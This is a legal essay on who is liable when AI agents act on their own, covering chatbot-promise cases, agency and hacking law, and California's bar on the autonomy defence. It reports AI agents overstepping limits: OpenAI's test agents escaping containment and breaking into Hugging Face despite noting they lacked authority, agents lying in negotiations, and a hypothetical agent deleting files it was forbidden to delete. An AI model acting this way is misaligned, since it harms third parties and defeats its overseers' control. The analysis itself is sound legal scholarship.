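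Moffatt's claim against Air Canada succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, although GZERO Media describes the ruling as making the airline honour its chatbot's promises. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It did not have to find that Air Canada meant to offer the discount.

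In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and recommended suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court, City News Service reports. Liang relied on the promise and sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim around the end of 2025, and the law firm Gowling WLG says neither side appealed.

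According to Sixth Tone, the court gave two reasons for ignoring the promise: AI has no legal status and so "cannot independently make legally binding expressions of intent", and the developer had not authorised the system to speak for the company. The first reason alone would also invalidate sales by vending machines, which have no legal status either, and China's e-commerce law gives effect to contracts that businesses make through automated systems. The second reason is better and explains the difference from *Moffatt*. Air Canada had installed its chatbot to tell customers about its services, whereas the Chinese developer had released a general-purpose assistant, which few users would think had the power to give away the company's money.

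Liang's complaint about the invented campus failed because the court required fault for liability. According to Song and Wang, the court found that the developer had taken reasonable care by using common methods of improving accuracy and warning users that answers might be wrong.

German courts have been stricter with false statements about third parties, partly because the victims sought a different remedy. In 2024 the regional court in Kiel ruled against a business-information website whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator blamed an automated process, but the court treated the report as the operator's own statement because the operator had chosen to publish information that way. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a temporary order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed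 that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court attributed the claim to xAI, which had published it through Grok's account on X.

Under German law, a victim can get an order to stop a false statement that is attributable to the defendant without proving that anyone was at fault, whereas damages usually require proof of intention or carelessness. *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (Stanford HAI, 2021) gives the example of a home assistant that hears its owner complain about a coworker and, unasked, posts vicious lies about the coworker online. A court applying German law could order the owner to take the post down without deciding what the owner intended. To award damages, it would have to find some fault, such as giving the assistant access to the account without adequate controls.

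### Buying what the user has forbidden

Suppose the office manager tells the coffee agent to keep costs down and never to buy equipment. The agent finds an espresso machine for £900 that comes with a year's free beans, and orders it through the company's account with the shop. The price is normal and the shop delivers the machine, but the manager wants to send it back.

If an employee had placed the order, whether the company had to pay would depend on the employee's authority. *Actual authority* covers what an employer has told the employee to do, or what the employee can reasonably infer from the employer's words and conduct. The employee would have none here, because the manager ruled out equipment. *Apparent authority* protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the employer has said or done, that the employee is allowed to make the deal. By giving the employee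 its account and card and paying for earlier orders, the company would have given the shop good reason to believe this. The shop does not know about the ban on equipment, so the company would have to pay.

Strictly speaking, these rules do not apply to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential American summary of the law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, even if it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. In the espresso machine example, the company still has to pay, because the order counts as its own act.

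It could make a large difference to a more unusual contract. A junior clerk who signed a lease on a warehouse would not normally bind the employer, because nothing the employer had done would suggest that the clerk had authority to sign it. If the coffee agent accepted the lease by email, section 9 of the American act might make the acceptance the company's own act, with no inquiry into authority. The tool premise would then leave the company worse off than if a disobedient clerk had signed the lease.

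Courts could avoid this by applying apparent authority to AI agents by analogy. UNCITRAL says its model law is not meant to displace the law of agency. The American commissioners also assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, so the company could argue that they never meant to cover a program that exceeds its limits. The other party might reply that a sentence in a prompt is not the kind of programming the commissioners had in mind.

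The law of mistake is unlikely to help the manager return the espresso machine. Section 10 of the American act lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, if there was no chance to correct them. A person whose own agent makes the error has no such right under that section and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which generally requires that the seller knew or had reason to know of the error. The company also fails under article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, because the order looked normal and the shop had no reason to suspect an error. The company would have a much better case if the agent had ordered 40 espresso machines for an office of five, or if the shop had received notice of the ban, for instance in a signed record of the user's mandate.

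Suppose the shop queries the order and the agent falsely replies that the manager has approved it. In agency law, people cannot give themselves apparent authority just by claiming to have it, because the shop's belief must come from something the company did. The second reason in the Hangzhou ruling leads to a similar result. But if the company had put the agent in charge of answering suppliers' questions, the shop could argue, as Moffatt did, that it was entitled to trust the answers.

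The company can also lose its right to object by what it does after the purchase. If the manager knows how the machine was ordered and starts making coffee with it, the company has probably ratified the purchase, meaning it has approved the deal afterwards and must pay as if it had authorised it from the start. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts. Staff who pay thousands of an agent's invoices without reading them may lack that knowledge, but Hoffman expects courts to treat a company as having known if it deliberately avoided looking.

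## Intention when no person intended the act

A company may have to pay for an espresso machine that its AI agent bought against orders, but criminal courts generally convict only defendants who had a guilty state of mind, known as mens rea. When an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, a prosecutor can usually find the people who built it and switched it on, but it is harder to find one who intended the break-in.

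### The guilty mind

In 1948 Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer, collected rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. A jury convicted him of stealing government property after the judge refused to let him rely on that belief. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because a person who takes something is a thief only if he means to steal. Juries ordinarily infer intention from conduct and circumstances, as Gervais and Nay point out.

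The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, distinguishes four guilty states of mind. Suppose it is a crime for the office manager's coffee agent to open an account under an invented name. A manager who tells the agent to do this acts with *purpose*. A manager who would prefer a real name, but is practically certain that the agent will use a false one, acts with *knowledge*. A manager who has read that the agent sometimes does this, and gives it the company card anyway, may be guilty of *recklessness*, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager who never thought about the risk, but should have, is at most guilty of *negligence*.

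Legislators can require a different state of mind for each element of an offence. A hacking statute might require intention to enter a computer but only recklessness about the damage done inside.

Companies have no minds, so American courts treat an employee's state of mind as the company's, and sometimes combine what several employees knew. Both approaches require employees who knew or intended something.

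### The American hacking statute

*AI Gone Rogue*, by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), sets out the offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that might cover the attack on Hugging Face. The most obvious applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information. Everything except intent is easy to prove. Practically any computer connected to the internet is "protected". The agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems without permission and took credentials, data and private code. OpenAI was running the agents for its own purposes, so a court could attribute the entry to the company.

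OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to hack, and had switched off filters to see how well the agents could do it. But they meant the agents to attack test machines, by the routes named in their tasks. According to OpenAI, nobody there knew about the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it ended.

A prosecutor could reply that a company intends whatever hacking is done by the hundreds of hackers it sets to work, but the history of the Act counts against this. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the access offences, and a Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions "rather than mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones".

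The case is strange because the missing state of mind appears in the records, where one agent acknowledged that it had no authority to attack Hugging Face. If an employee had written that and carried on, a prosecutor would hardly need more evidence, and the employee's knowledge would count as the company's. But the agents that wrote as if they knew are not persons, and apparently nobody at OpenAI knew.

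Two of the other offences are harder to prove because one requires intent to defraud and the other requires knowingly transmitting code and intentionally causing damage. Cohen and colleagues focus more on an offence that involves recklessness. They argue that a company could be disregarding a known risk if it sets a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet.

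That may well be reckless, but it is not the offence. The offence, as they quote it, covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". The damage can be reckless, but the access must be intentional. The wording would fit a burglar who carelessly breaks a vase, but not a neighbour who carelessly lent the burglar a ladder.

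It is also unclear whether the agents caused damage. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying files does not necessarily do either. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to crash anything, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the access. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a civil claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had unintentionally damaged a car. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable for harm it did not intend. But Morris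 wrote his program to get into other people's computers and Porsche chose to send the update, whereas no person chose the entry at Hugging Face.

Victims can also sue under the Act, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that they might rely on recklessness or foreseeability. But they can sue only over a violation of the Act, so the same element is missing. Congress also barred claims under the Act for the negligent design of software, which is close to what a victim of a disobedient agent would want to allege.

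### The British statute

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 would not normally apply to an attack by one American company's agents on another American company. It is more relevant to the AI Security Institute, whose agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Lawyers have still used the Hugging Face attack to test the Act, and the Act fails at much the same point as the American statute.

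Under section 1, a prosecutor must prove that a person caused a computer to perform a function, intended to secure access to a program or data, and knew that this access was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff caused computers to run the agents. They also intended the agents to access test machines, and the Act does not require them to have had a particular computer in mind. But OpenAI was entitled to attack those test machines, so a prosecution would fail on authorisation and knowledge. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) likewise concludes that the intention section 1 requires seems to be missing.

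Section 3 looks more promising. It covers a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it. "Doing an act" includes causing one, so the section could cover someone whose agent carries out the act. But recklessness again concerns only the harm, not the lack of authorisation. HSF Kramer doubts that section 3 covers an operator who did not know that the agent would act against anyone else's system. Parliament added a more serious offence in 2015 for acts that risk grave damage, such as loss of life, but kept the requirement that the defendant know the act is unauthorised.

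Legislators in both countries were willing to punish recklessness about the damage an intruder causes, but not recklessness about whether an intrusion happens.

### Recklessness, wilful blindness and innocent agents

If a statute covered reckless intrusion, the organisations whose agents attacked real targets in 2026 would not be equally exposed to liability. Anthropic believed its test machines had no internet access. It may have been careless to believe this, but it could not consciously disregard a risk it did not know about. The AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so it knew they could reach real people, though it says it had not realised the agents needed to be told to leave those people alone.

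OpenAI is in the worst position, since it restarted its tests on 7 July after repeated signs that its agents were getting out. Its best defence is that it thought it had fixed the problem, because recklessness depends on the risk a defendant actually recognised.

Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real-world cyber harm. Gervais and Nay suggest a similar, narrow offence of endangerment for people who deploy inadequately controlled AI in high-risk settings. Dangerous driving is a familiar model, since a driver can commit it without hitting anyone. A prosecutor would not need to prove that anybody intended a break-in. It would be difficult to decide which risks are unjustifiable, especially when a company is testing how dangerous its model is. Gervais and Nay warn that too broad an offence would discourage innovation,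 and they want criminal law to remain a last resort.

Under existing law, a prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, a doctrine that prevents defendants from relying on ignorance they arranged for themselves. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact very probably existed and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Gervais and Nay think courts may infer guilty knowledge when a company declines to investigate how an opaque system behaves under stress.

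This would stretch the doctrine considerably. Failing to look is usually just careless, and OpenAI's agents escaped during the kind of testing that Gervais and Nay recommend. The doctrine also concerns facts that already exist, and on 7 July there was no break-in at Hugging Face, only some chance of one. Wilful blindness also substitutes for knowledge, but the American Act requires intention. The doctrine would fit better if staff suspected that their agents were inside another company's network and switched off the logs to avoid finding out.

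Another doctrine covers people who commit crimes through others. In an 1840 English case, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder because the boy was an *innocent agent*, someone who does the act without guilt. American federal law has a comparable rule for anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if that person did it directly.

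By analogy, this doctrine would apply to a criminal who sends an AI agent to rob a company, even if the agent finds its own way in, just as the poison reached the baby by a route the mother had not planned. It does not help with the Hugging Face incident, because it requires a person with a guilty mind behind the act, as the mother was behind the boy's, and no such person is known to have been behind what OpenAI's agents did.

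### An executive order, no known charges and two lawsuits

About five weeks before the attack, President Trump signed an executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In section 4, he told the Attorney General to prioritize cases under the hacking statute and other criminal laws against anyone who "utilizes AI" to illegally break into or damage computers. His example was using AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose.

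Cohen and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they warn that it has created a new risk of prosecution and lawsuits for companies that weaken an agent's safeguards during tests. The President asked for more enforcement against access that was already illegal, and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that section 4 confers no new authorities. The words "utilizes" and "employing" are also a better description of a thief using an AI agent than of a company whose agents have disobeyed it.

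No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over the attack. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Florida's attorney general has announced a criminal investigation, but it concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting (AI Law Wiki, 2026, *News May 12 2026*).

State officials have otherwise used their civil powers. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then issued a subpoena. The state wants to know whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

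A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. According to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), the group wants a court order against further unauthorised access and seeks no damages. Hugging Face is not a party, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group relies on California's computer-crime law and alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission", according to the complaint as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Knowledge may be easier to prove than intention, but the group still has to show that somebody at OpenAI had that knowledge. It also cites a new California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but removing that defence does not prove what anyone knew.

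California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided this problem when he sued on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing, and neither claim requires that anyone intended a break-in. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The problem therefore seems persistent, but it is unclear from that figure how many of those incidents OpenAI's staff knew about in early July.

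In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. That knowledge would not show that OpenAI knew a model was inside Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. In a criminal trial, the difference could decide the case, because ignoring a sign may be reckless, while missing one is at most negligent. OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out for a problem every major lab faces. If every major lab does face it, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

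### Holding people to reasonable care

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that present AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a rule that depends on intention may shield their users from liability. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that, where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program should have to take reasonable care.

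Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that the reason lawyers care about a defendant's actual thoughts does not apply to a computer program. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats had some understanding that the statements were threatening, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of a mistaken conviction. A program has no such fear and no freedom to protect. They also argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

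Two US senators proposed something similar for securities law in December 2023. Under their bill, the authorities would not have to prove a guilty state of mind, but defendants could escape liability by showing that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. If a court applied this approach to the Hugging Face break-in, it would ask whether a reasonable laboratory would have restarted those tests in July, and would not have to decide whose idea the break-in was.

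But the defendant is a person, not the program. Ayres and Balkin write that human beings are "always the real parties in interest", and human beings can fear prison. An engineer who might go to jail for an agent's unexpected act may abandon a useful safety test, so the argument from freedom applies to AI developers too, at least in criminal cases. Ayres and Balkin's approach works much better for their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, where courts usually order the defendant to pay money. Supervising an agent badly is wrong, but it is a different wrong from breaking into a computer, and a conviction for hacking would suggest that they were the same.

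Their presumption also covers only foreseeable consequences, so no one would be responsible for an act that nobody could have expected. Such acts may become rare. Mishcon de Reya observes that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen an attack like this one.

### Treating intention as a legal function

Gervais and Nay think that Ayres and Balkin make too much of the fact that machines lack minds. Criminal courts already find intention where no individual had the exact intention in question. They convict companies, and when a gunman aims at one person and kills another, they transfer his intention to the actual victim. Gervais and Nay conclude that intention is a device for allocating responsibility, and that a court can treat an AI agent's act as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, without making the agent a person.

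They propose five factors. The first is "autonomy and initiative", or how far the system starts actions and chooses its methods without human control. The further its eventual behaviour departs from the original direction, the stronger the case for treating the act as intentional. The second is whether the system keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles. The third is whether its designers made it likely to win people's trust. The fourth is how hard its behaviour is to explain. The fifth is how risky the setting is, and they favour a lower threshold in finance, healthcare and services for children.

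This is one of the few proposals that gives initiative legal weight, but its factors measure different things. The first two describe the agent's behaviour, the third describes a choice by its designers, and the last two are reasons for caution. Opacity is a good reason to make a company explain itself, but it does not make an act more deliberate. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents scored high on initiative, persistence and risk, but nobody had relied on them, and they had written down much of their reasoning. Gervais and Nay do not say how a court should weigh such a mixed result.

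They also do not use the factors to convict anyone. They refuse to attribute mens rea to a machine, because nobody can meaningfully punish it, and look instead at whether the people who deployed it were reckless. Their position is close to Ayres and Balkin's. The main difference is that recklessness requires awareness of the risk, whereas a person can fail to take reasonable care without noticing any risk.

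### Fifty obstructed servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay support their second factor with an experiment. They asked an AI agent to build a working web server that checks users' identities, then obstructed it with missing software, denied access to certain files, network ports occupied by other programs, and settings that became corrupted partway through. They ran 50 trials, randomly varying the order and severity of these failures, and logged the agent's reasoning and actions.

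The agent did not switch to a different goal in any of the 50 trials, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command and usually tried another approach. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the obstacles were mild. Gervais and Nay think the agent responded to mild obstacles with small repairs, but to severe ones by starting again, sometimes in another programming language. In several trials that counted as failures, it had written complete code that the obstructed machine could not run.

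In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. Gervais and Nay told one to keep costs down, preserve flexibility and get access to the source code. They told the other to raise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither agent had a template or a list of tactics. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents added terms that nobody had specified. They also lied, citing budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

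Gervais and Nay accept that these were controlled tests of particular abilities and do not represent all AI systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They present this as more evidence of how far AI can go without direction, but it also weakens the results, because an AI product did much of the checking. The sample was also small. With no change of goal in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a much lower rate could produce many that change their goal.

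The larger problem is that persistence towards a goal people set is weak evidence of initiative. If anything, an agent that never changes its goal is doing what people told it to do. Courts treat persistence as evidence of purpose because it rules out accident. A burglar who tries five windows is not there by accident, but his persistence does not show whether the burglary was his own idea or his employer's, which is the question that matters with an AI agent.

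The server agent showed modest initiative by choosing its own methods, like the coffee agent that changes supplier when prices rise. Nobody had forbidden the server agent to use another programming language, so the trials could not show whether it would break a rule to reach its goal. The lies in the negotiations come closer to rule-breaking, since nobody had asked for them. But bluffing about a budget is common in human bargaining, and an agent told to keep costs down could reasonably take it as permitted.

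A better test would give agents an impossible task and a clear prohibition, then count how many violated the prohibition. OpenAI accidentally ran a similar test, since many of its tasks were probably impossible and hundreds of agents broke the limits in their instructions. Some also abandoned their own tasks to help others, a kind of goal change that Gervais and Nay never saw.

Gervais and Nay's first experiment is more useful as evidence about people. Anyone who knows that an agent tries another route whenever it is blocked should expect some of those routes to be forbidden. Gervais and Nay argue that such results make it harder for developers to deny that they knew of the risk. This argument is particularly strong against OpenAI, which had trained its research model to be highly persistent.

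### Agents with legal duties of their own

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) starts from the fact that the legal system "always aims its commands at human beings". Even laws that protect animals do so by imposing duties on people. The paper proposes giving AI agents legal duties directly and designing them to refuse illegal acts, even when their users want them. Engineers would not have to translate every statute into code, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language. The need for such agents is greatest where the stakes are high, as in government.

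The proposal is attractive because it would put the agent itself under a duty at the moment of the act. Nobody at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a legal command addressed to OpenAI's staff had no decision to influence. The agents did decide, and some considered whether they were allowed to. An agent built to obey the hacking laws would have stopped at that point. The proposal is meant to prevent crimes, whereas mens rea matters after one has been committed.

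The attack also shows that an agent can know a rule and still break it. Agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their authority and attacked it anyway. But when OpenAI repeated the test with its coding product's instructions and software, it found that design can make a large difference.

It is less clear what an obedient agent should do when judges disagree, as they did about Perplexity's shopping assistant. A cautious agent would have refused to shop on Amazon until the appeals court ruled, which would have inconvenienced its users and turned out to be unnecessary.

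Giving agents duties also brings back the question of their mental states. If the law forbids agents to *intentionally* access a computer without permission, a court has to decide whether an agent can intend anything. Legislators could avoid that question by writing the duty without a mental element. The penalty would still fall on the developer or deployer, because an agent has no money and nothing to fear. The proposal works best as a way to specify the reasonable care that Ayres and Balkin leave vague, which includes building agents that obey the hacking laws.

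### Making the agent a defendant

None of these proposals requires AI agents to have the rights of a legal person. Some scholars would go further, and Gervais and Nay discuss Gabriel Hallevy's 2010 argument for holding AI systems themselves criminally liable. Personhood has one advantage. English vicarious liability currently fails because no other legal person is liable. With personhood, the agents at Hugging Face would be persons whose messages showed that they knew they had no authority, and OpenAI could be liable for them as an employer is for its staff.

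But a prosecutor would first have to decide whom to charge. About 700 agents took part, running on two underlying models, and each agent existed only for its own run. Gervais and Nay object that a court cannot punish, deter or shame an AI system, and that its developer or deployer would pay any fine. Legislators who want companies to answer for their agents, as employers do for their employees, can write that into a statute without making each agent a defendant. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also look for a way to trace culpability through AI systems without making them legal persons.

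In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan objects to legal personhood for AI agents on historical grounds. For two thousand years, she argues, non-human legal persons such as companies and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts for itself, sometimes with no identifiable human in charge. Declaring the agent a legal person would not give it an officeholder. Legislators would have to appoint one, most likely someone at the company that runs the agent, whom a court can already summon.

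## Whether "the AI did it by itself" is a defence to a civil claim

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the break-in at Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove hacking. Civil claims usually require less. A claimant in negligence has to prove carelessness, and people can be careless about an act they never wanted. The defendant's natural reply is the autonomy defence, which is that the AI caused the harm by itself and nobody should be liable for an act that no person chose.

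Suppose a bookkeeping firm has an AI agent tidy its clients' folders and tells it never to delete anything. The drive fills up, and the agent makes room by deleting a café owner's folder and its backup. The folder held ten years of invoices and some scanned family photographs that the owner had stored there for safety. The owner wants the firm, or the company that developed the agent, to pay.

### From carelessness to damages

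To win in negligence, the café owner must prove duty, breach, causation and foreseeability. A bookkeeper clearly owes a client a duty to look after the client's papers. A duty is harder to establish against the developer, which has never heard of the café. The firm breached its duty if a reasonable firm would have done more, for instance by giving the agent an account that could not delete files. The breach caused the loss if the folder would have survived with that precaution. The loss must also be of a kind that a reasonable firm could have foreseen. Courts do not require anyone to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, so it would not matter that nobody predicted the full drive.

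Even a careless defendant can escape liability for harm if a later, independent event counts as its *superseding cause*. If a driver dents a parked van and a passer-by then sets fire to it, the driver pays for the dent but not for the fire. In California, the defendant must prove the superseding cause. Under the state's standard jury instruction, a third party's later conduct must have been highly unusual, the defendant must have had no reason to expect it, and the harm must differ in kind from the harm to be expected from the defendant's carelessness.

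The law does not recognise the agent as a third party, or as a party of any kind. Its decision to delete the folder is a little like the passer-by's decision to start a fire, in that it came after the firm's carelessness, nobody asked for it, and the firm had ruled it out. But if the agent is just the firm's equipment, its misbehaviour does not break the chain of causation, just as a faulty brake would not.

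The defence is weak even if a court treats the agent's choice like a person's. In 1962, three officers in charge of young offenders on an English island went to bed and left them unsupervised. Some of the boys took a yacht and damaged another. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords held that the officers could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care. The boys had chosen to escape, but the officers' job was to prevent escapes, and boys escaping from an island were likely to use someone's boat. A laboratory that tries to confine its agents, and has seen them get out before, is more like those officers than like the driver who dented the van.

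### California's bar on blaming the machine

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, in force since January 2026. It covers developers, deployers and ordinary users.

Legislators acted against this defence before there was much evidence of anyone using it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had used the defence successfully. The only attempt it cited was by Air Canada, which had told a Canadian tribunal that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The bill's sponsors wanted to act before a defendant succeeded. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the two sponsors, complained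 that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop. It argued that companies that profit from a machine's intended autonomy should not be able to blame that autonomy when the machine hurts someone.

The technology industry's objections to the bill varied in quality. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, objected that the bill barred a defence before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet, another trade group, feared that it would create strict liability. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability, and asked what recourse victims would have if companies could blame their software. The committee was right that the bill does not create strict liability, since a plaintiff must still prove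 every element of the claim.

In June 2025 TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce made a better objection, that a judge might read the bill as excluding any evidence about what the AI did, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The enacted law addresses this in nearly the same words. Defendants keep "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence of "the comparative fault of any other person or entity." Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility, for instance between the bookkeeping firm and the developer.

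### Whether "it was unforeseeable" brings the defence back

No court appears to have applied the statute yet, and its two halves are in tension. It bars the bookkeeping firm's lawyer from arguing that the firm is not responsible because the agent decided to delete the folder, but allows the lawyer to argue that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent to delete a folder after being told not to. A jury could hear the same evidence in support of either argument.

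Unlike the foreseeability argument, the autonomy defence would protect a firm that knew its agent sometimes deleted files, because the agent would still have made the choice. The foreseeability argument fails once the café owner proves that the firm knew or should have known of the risk. Under the statute, the dispute is therefore about what people could have expected of the machine rather than what the machine is like. This helps claimants when a failure is familiar, but it helps the first victim of a new kind of misbehaviour much less.

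The statute also leaves the heavier burden on the claimant. It bars an argument that the defendant would have had to prove, since a defendant who relies on a superseding cause bears that burden. But the defendant can still dispute foreseeability, which the claimant usually has to prove as part of duty and breach.

Claimants will probably quote the Assembly committee's remark that autonomy might prompt defendants to argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose." But the remark came from an earlier analysis and was about a version of the bill that did not mention foreseeability, so judges are unlikely to prefer it to words the legislature added later. The remark may still help against a defendant who pleads that the AI's choice was a superseding cause. The statute preserves only "other" affirmative defences, and this plea would in substance be the barred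 one. If the alleged superseding cause was a hacker's intervention, the defendant would be pointing to another person's conduct, which the statute allows.

Much then depends on how specifically a court describes the act. Some harmful act by an AI agent is always foreseeable, so the argument from foreseeability is worthless if the act is described that broadly, whereas the deletion of a particular folder by a particular agent on a particular night is never foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's suggestion that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when particular instances are not. Yao accepts that this may establish some duty of care but thinks it does not show how to divide fault among several parties.

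A court would do better to use a narrower class, such as the acts that the same precaution would have prevented. An account without permission to delete would have stopped the agent from erasing any folder for any reason, so the firm should have to foresee only that the agent might delete something it should keep.

On that approach, a defendant will find it hard to call an expressly forbidden act unforeseeable. The bookkeeping firm told the agent not to delete anything because the firm had thought of that possibility. OpenAI likewise warned its agents against taking other routes to the flag. Such a warning is also a precaution, so it helps the defendant show that it took some care. Whether an instruction in a prompt was enough care is a question of breach, and depends on how reliably agents obey such instructions. The argument from foreseeability is stronger when nobody thought of forbidding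 the act, although a claimant can then ask why nobody thought of it.

### The English view of autonomous acts

England has no equivalent statute, and its courts have not yet ruled on an injury caused by an AI agent. The nearest thing to an authority is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, which the taskforce says covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*).

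The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". By that definition, every AI is autonomous, so a defendant can hardly present autonomy as an extraordinary event. But the definition, which A&O Shearman call "deceptively simple and all-encompassing", is too broad to show whether the machine itself selected a particular act.

A knife manufacturer knows that criminals may use its knives but is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The taskforce thinks an AI developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the system. The exceptions are where the AI was "obviously dangerous", or where the defendant could have prevented the misuse and should have done so. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce added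 that liability for a more general-purpose system would require more extreme circumstances.

The taskforce reached the opposite result for an AI's autonomous acts, concluding that liability is "highly likely" unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This is surprising at first because, as Freshfields report, an autonomous act is closer in substance to a human decision, which is what protects the knife manufacturer. But if the AI's choice broke the chain of causation, there might be nobody the law could hold responsible.

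That concern is about compensation, not causation, and does not explain the difference very well on its own, since criminals often cannot pay either. A better reason is that a model, unlike a knife, has tendencies to act unprompted, and its developer shapes these through training and testing much more than it shapes what strangers want.

### Why it matters who started it

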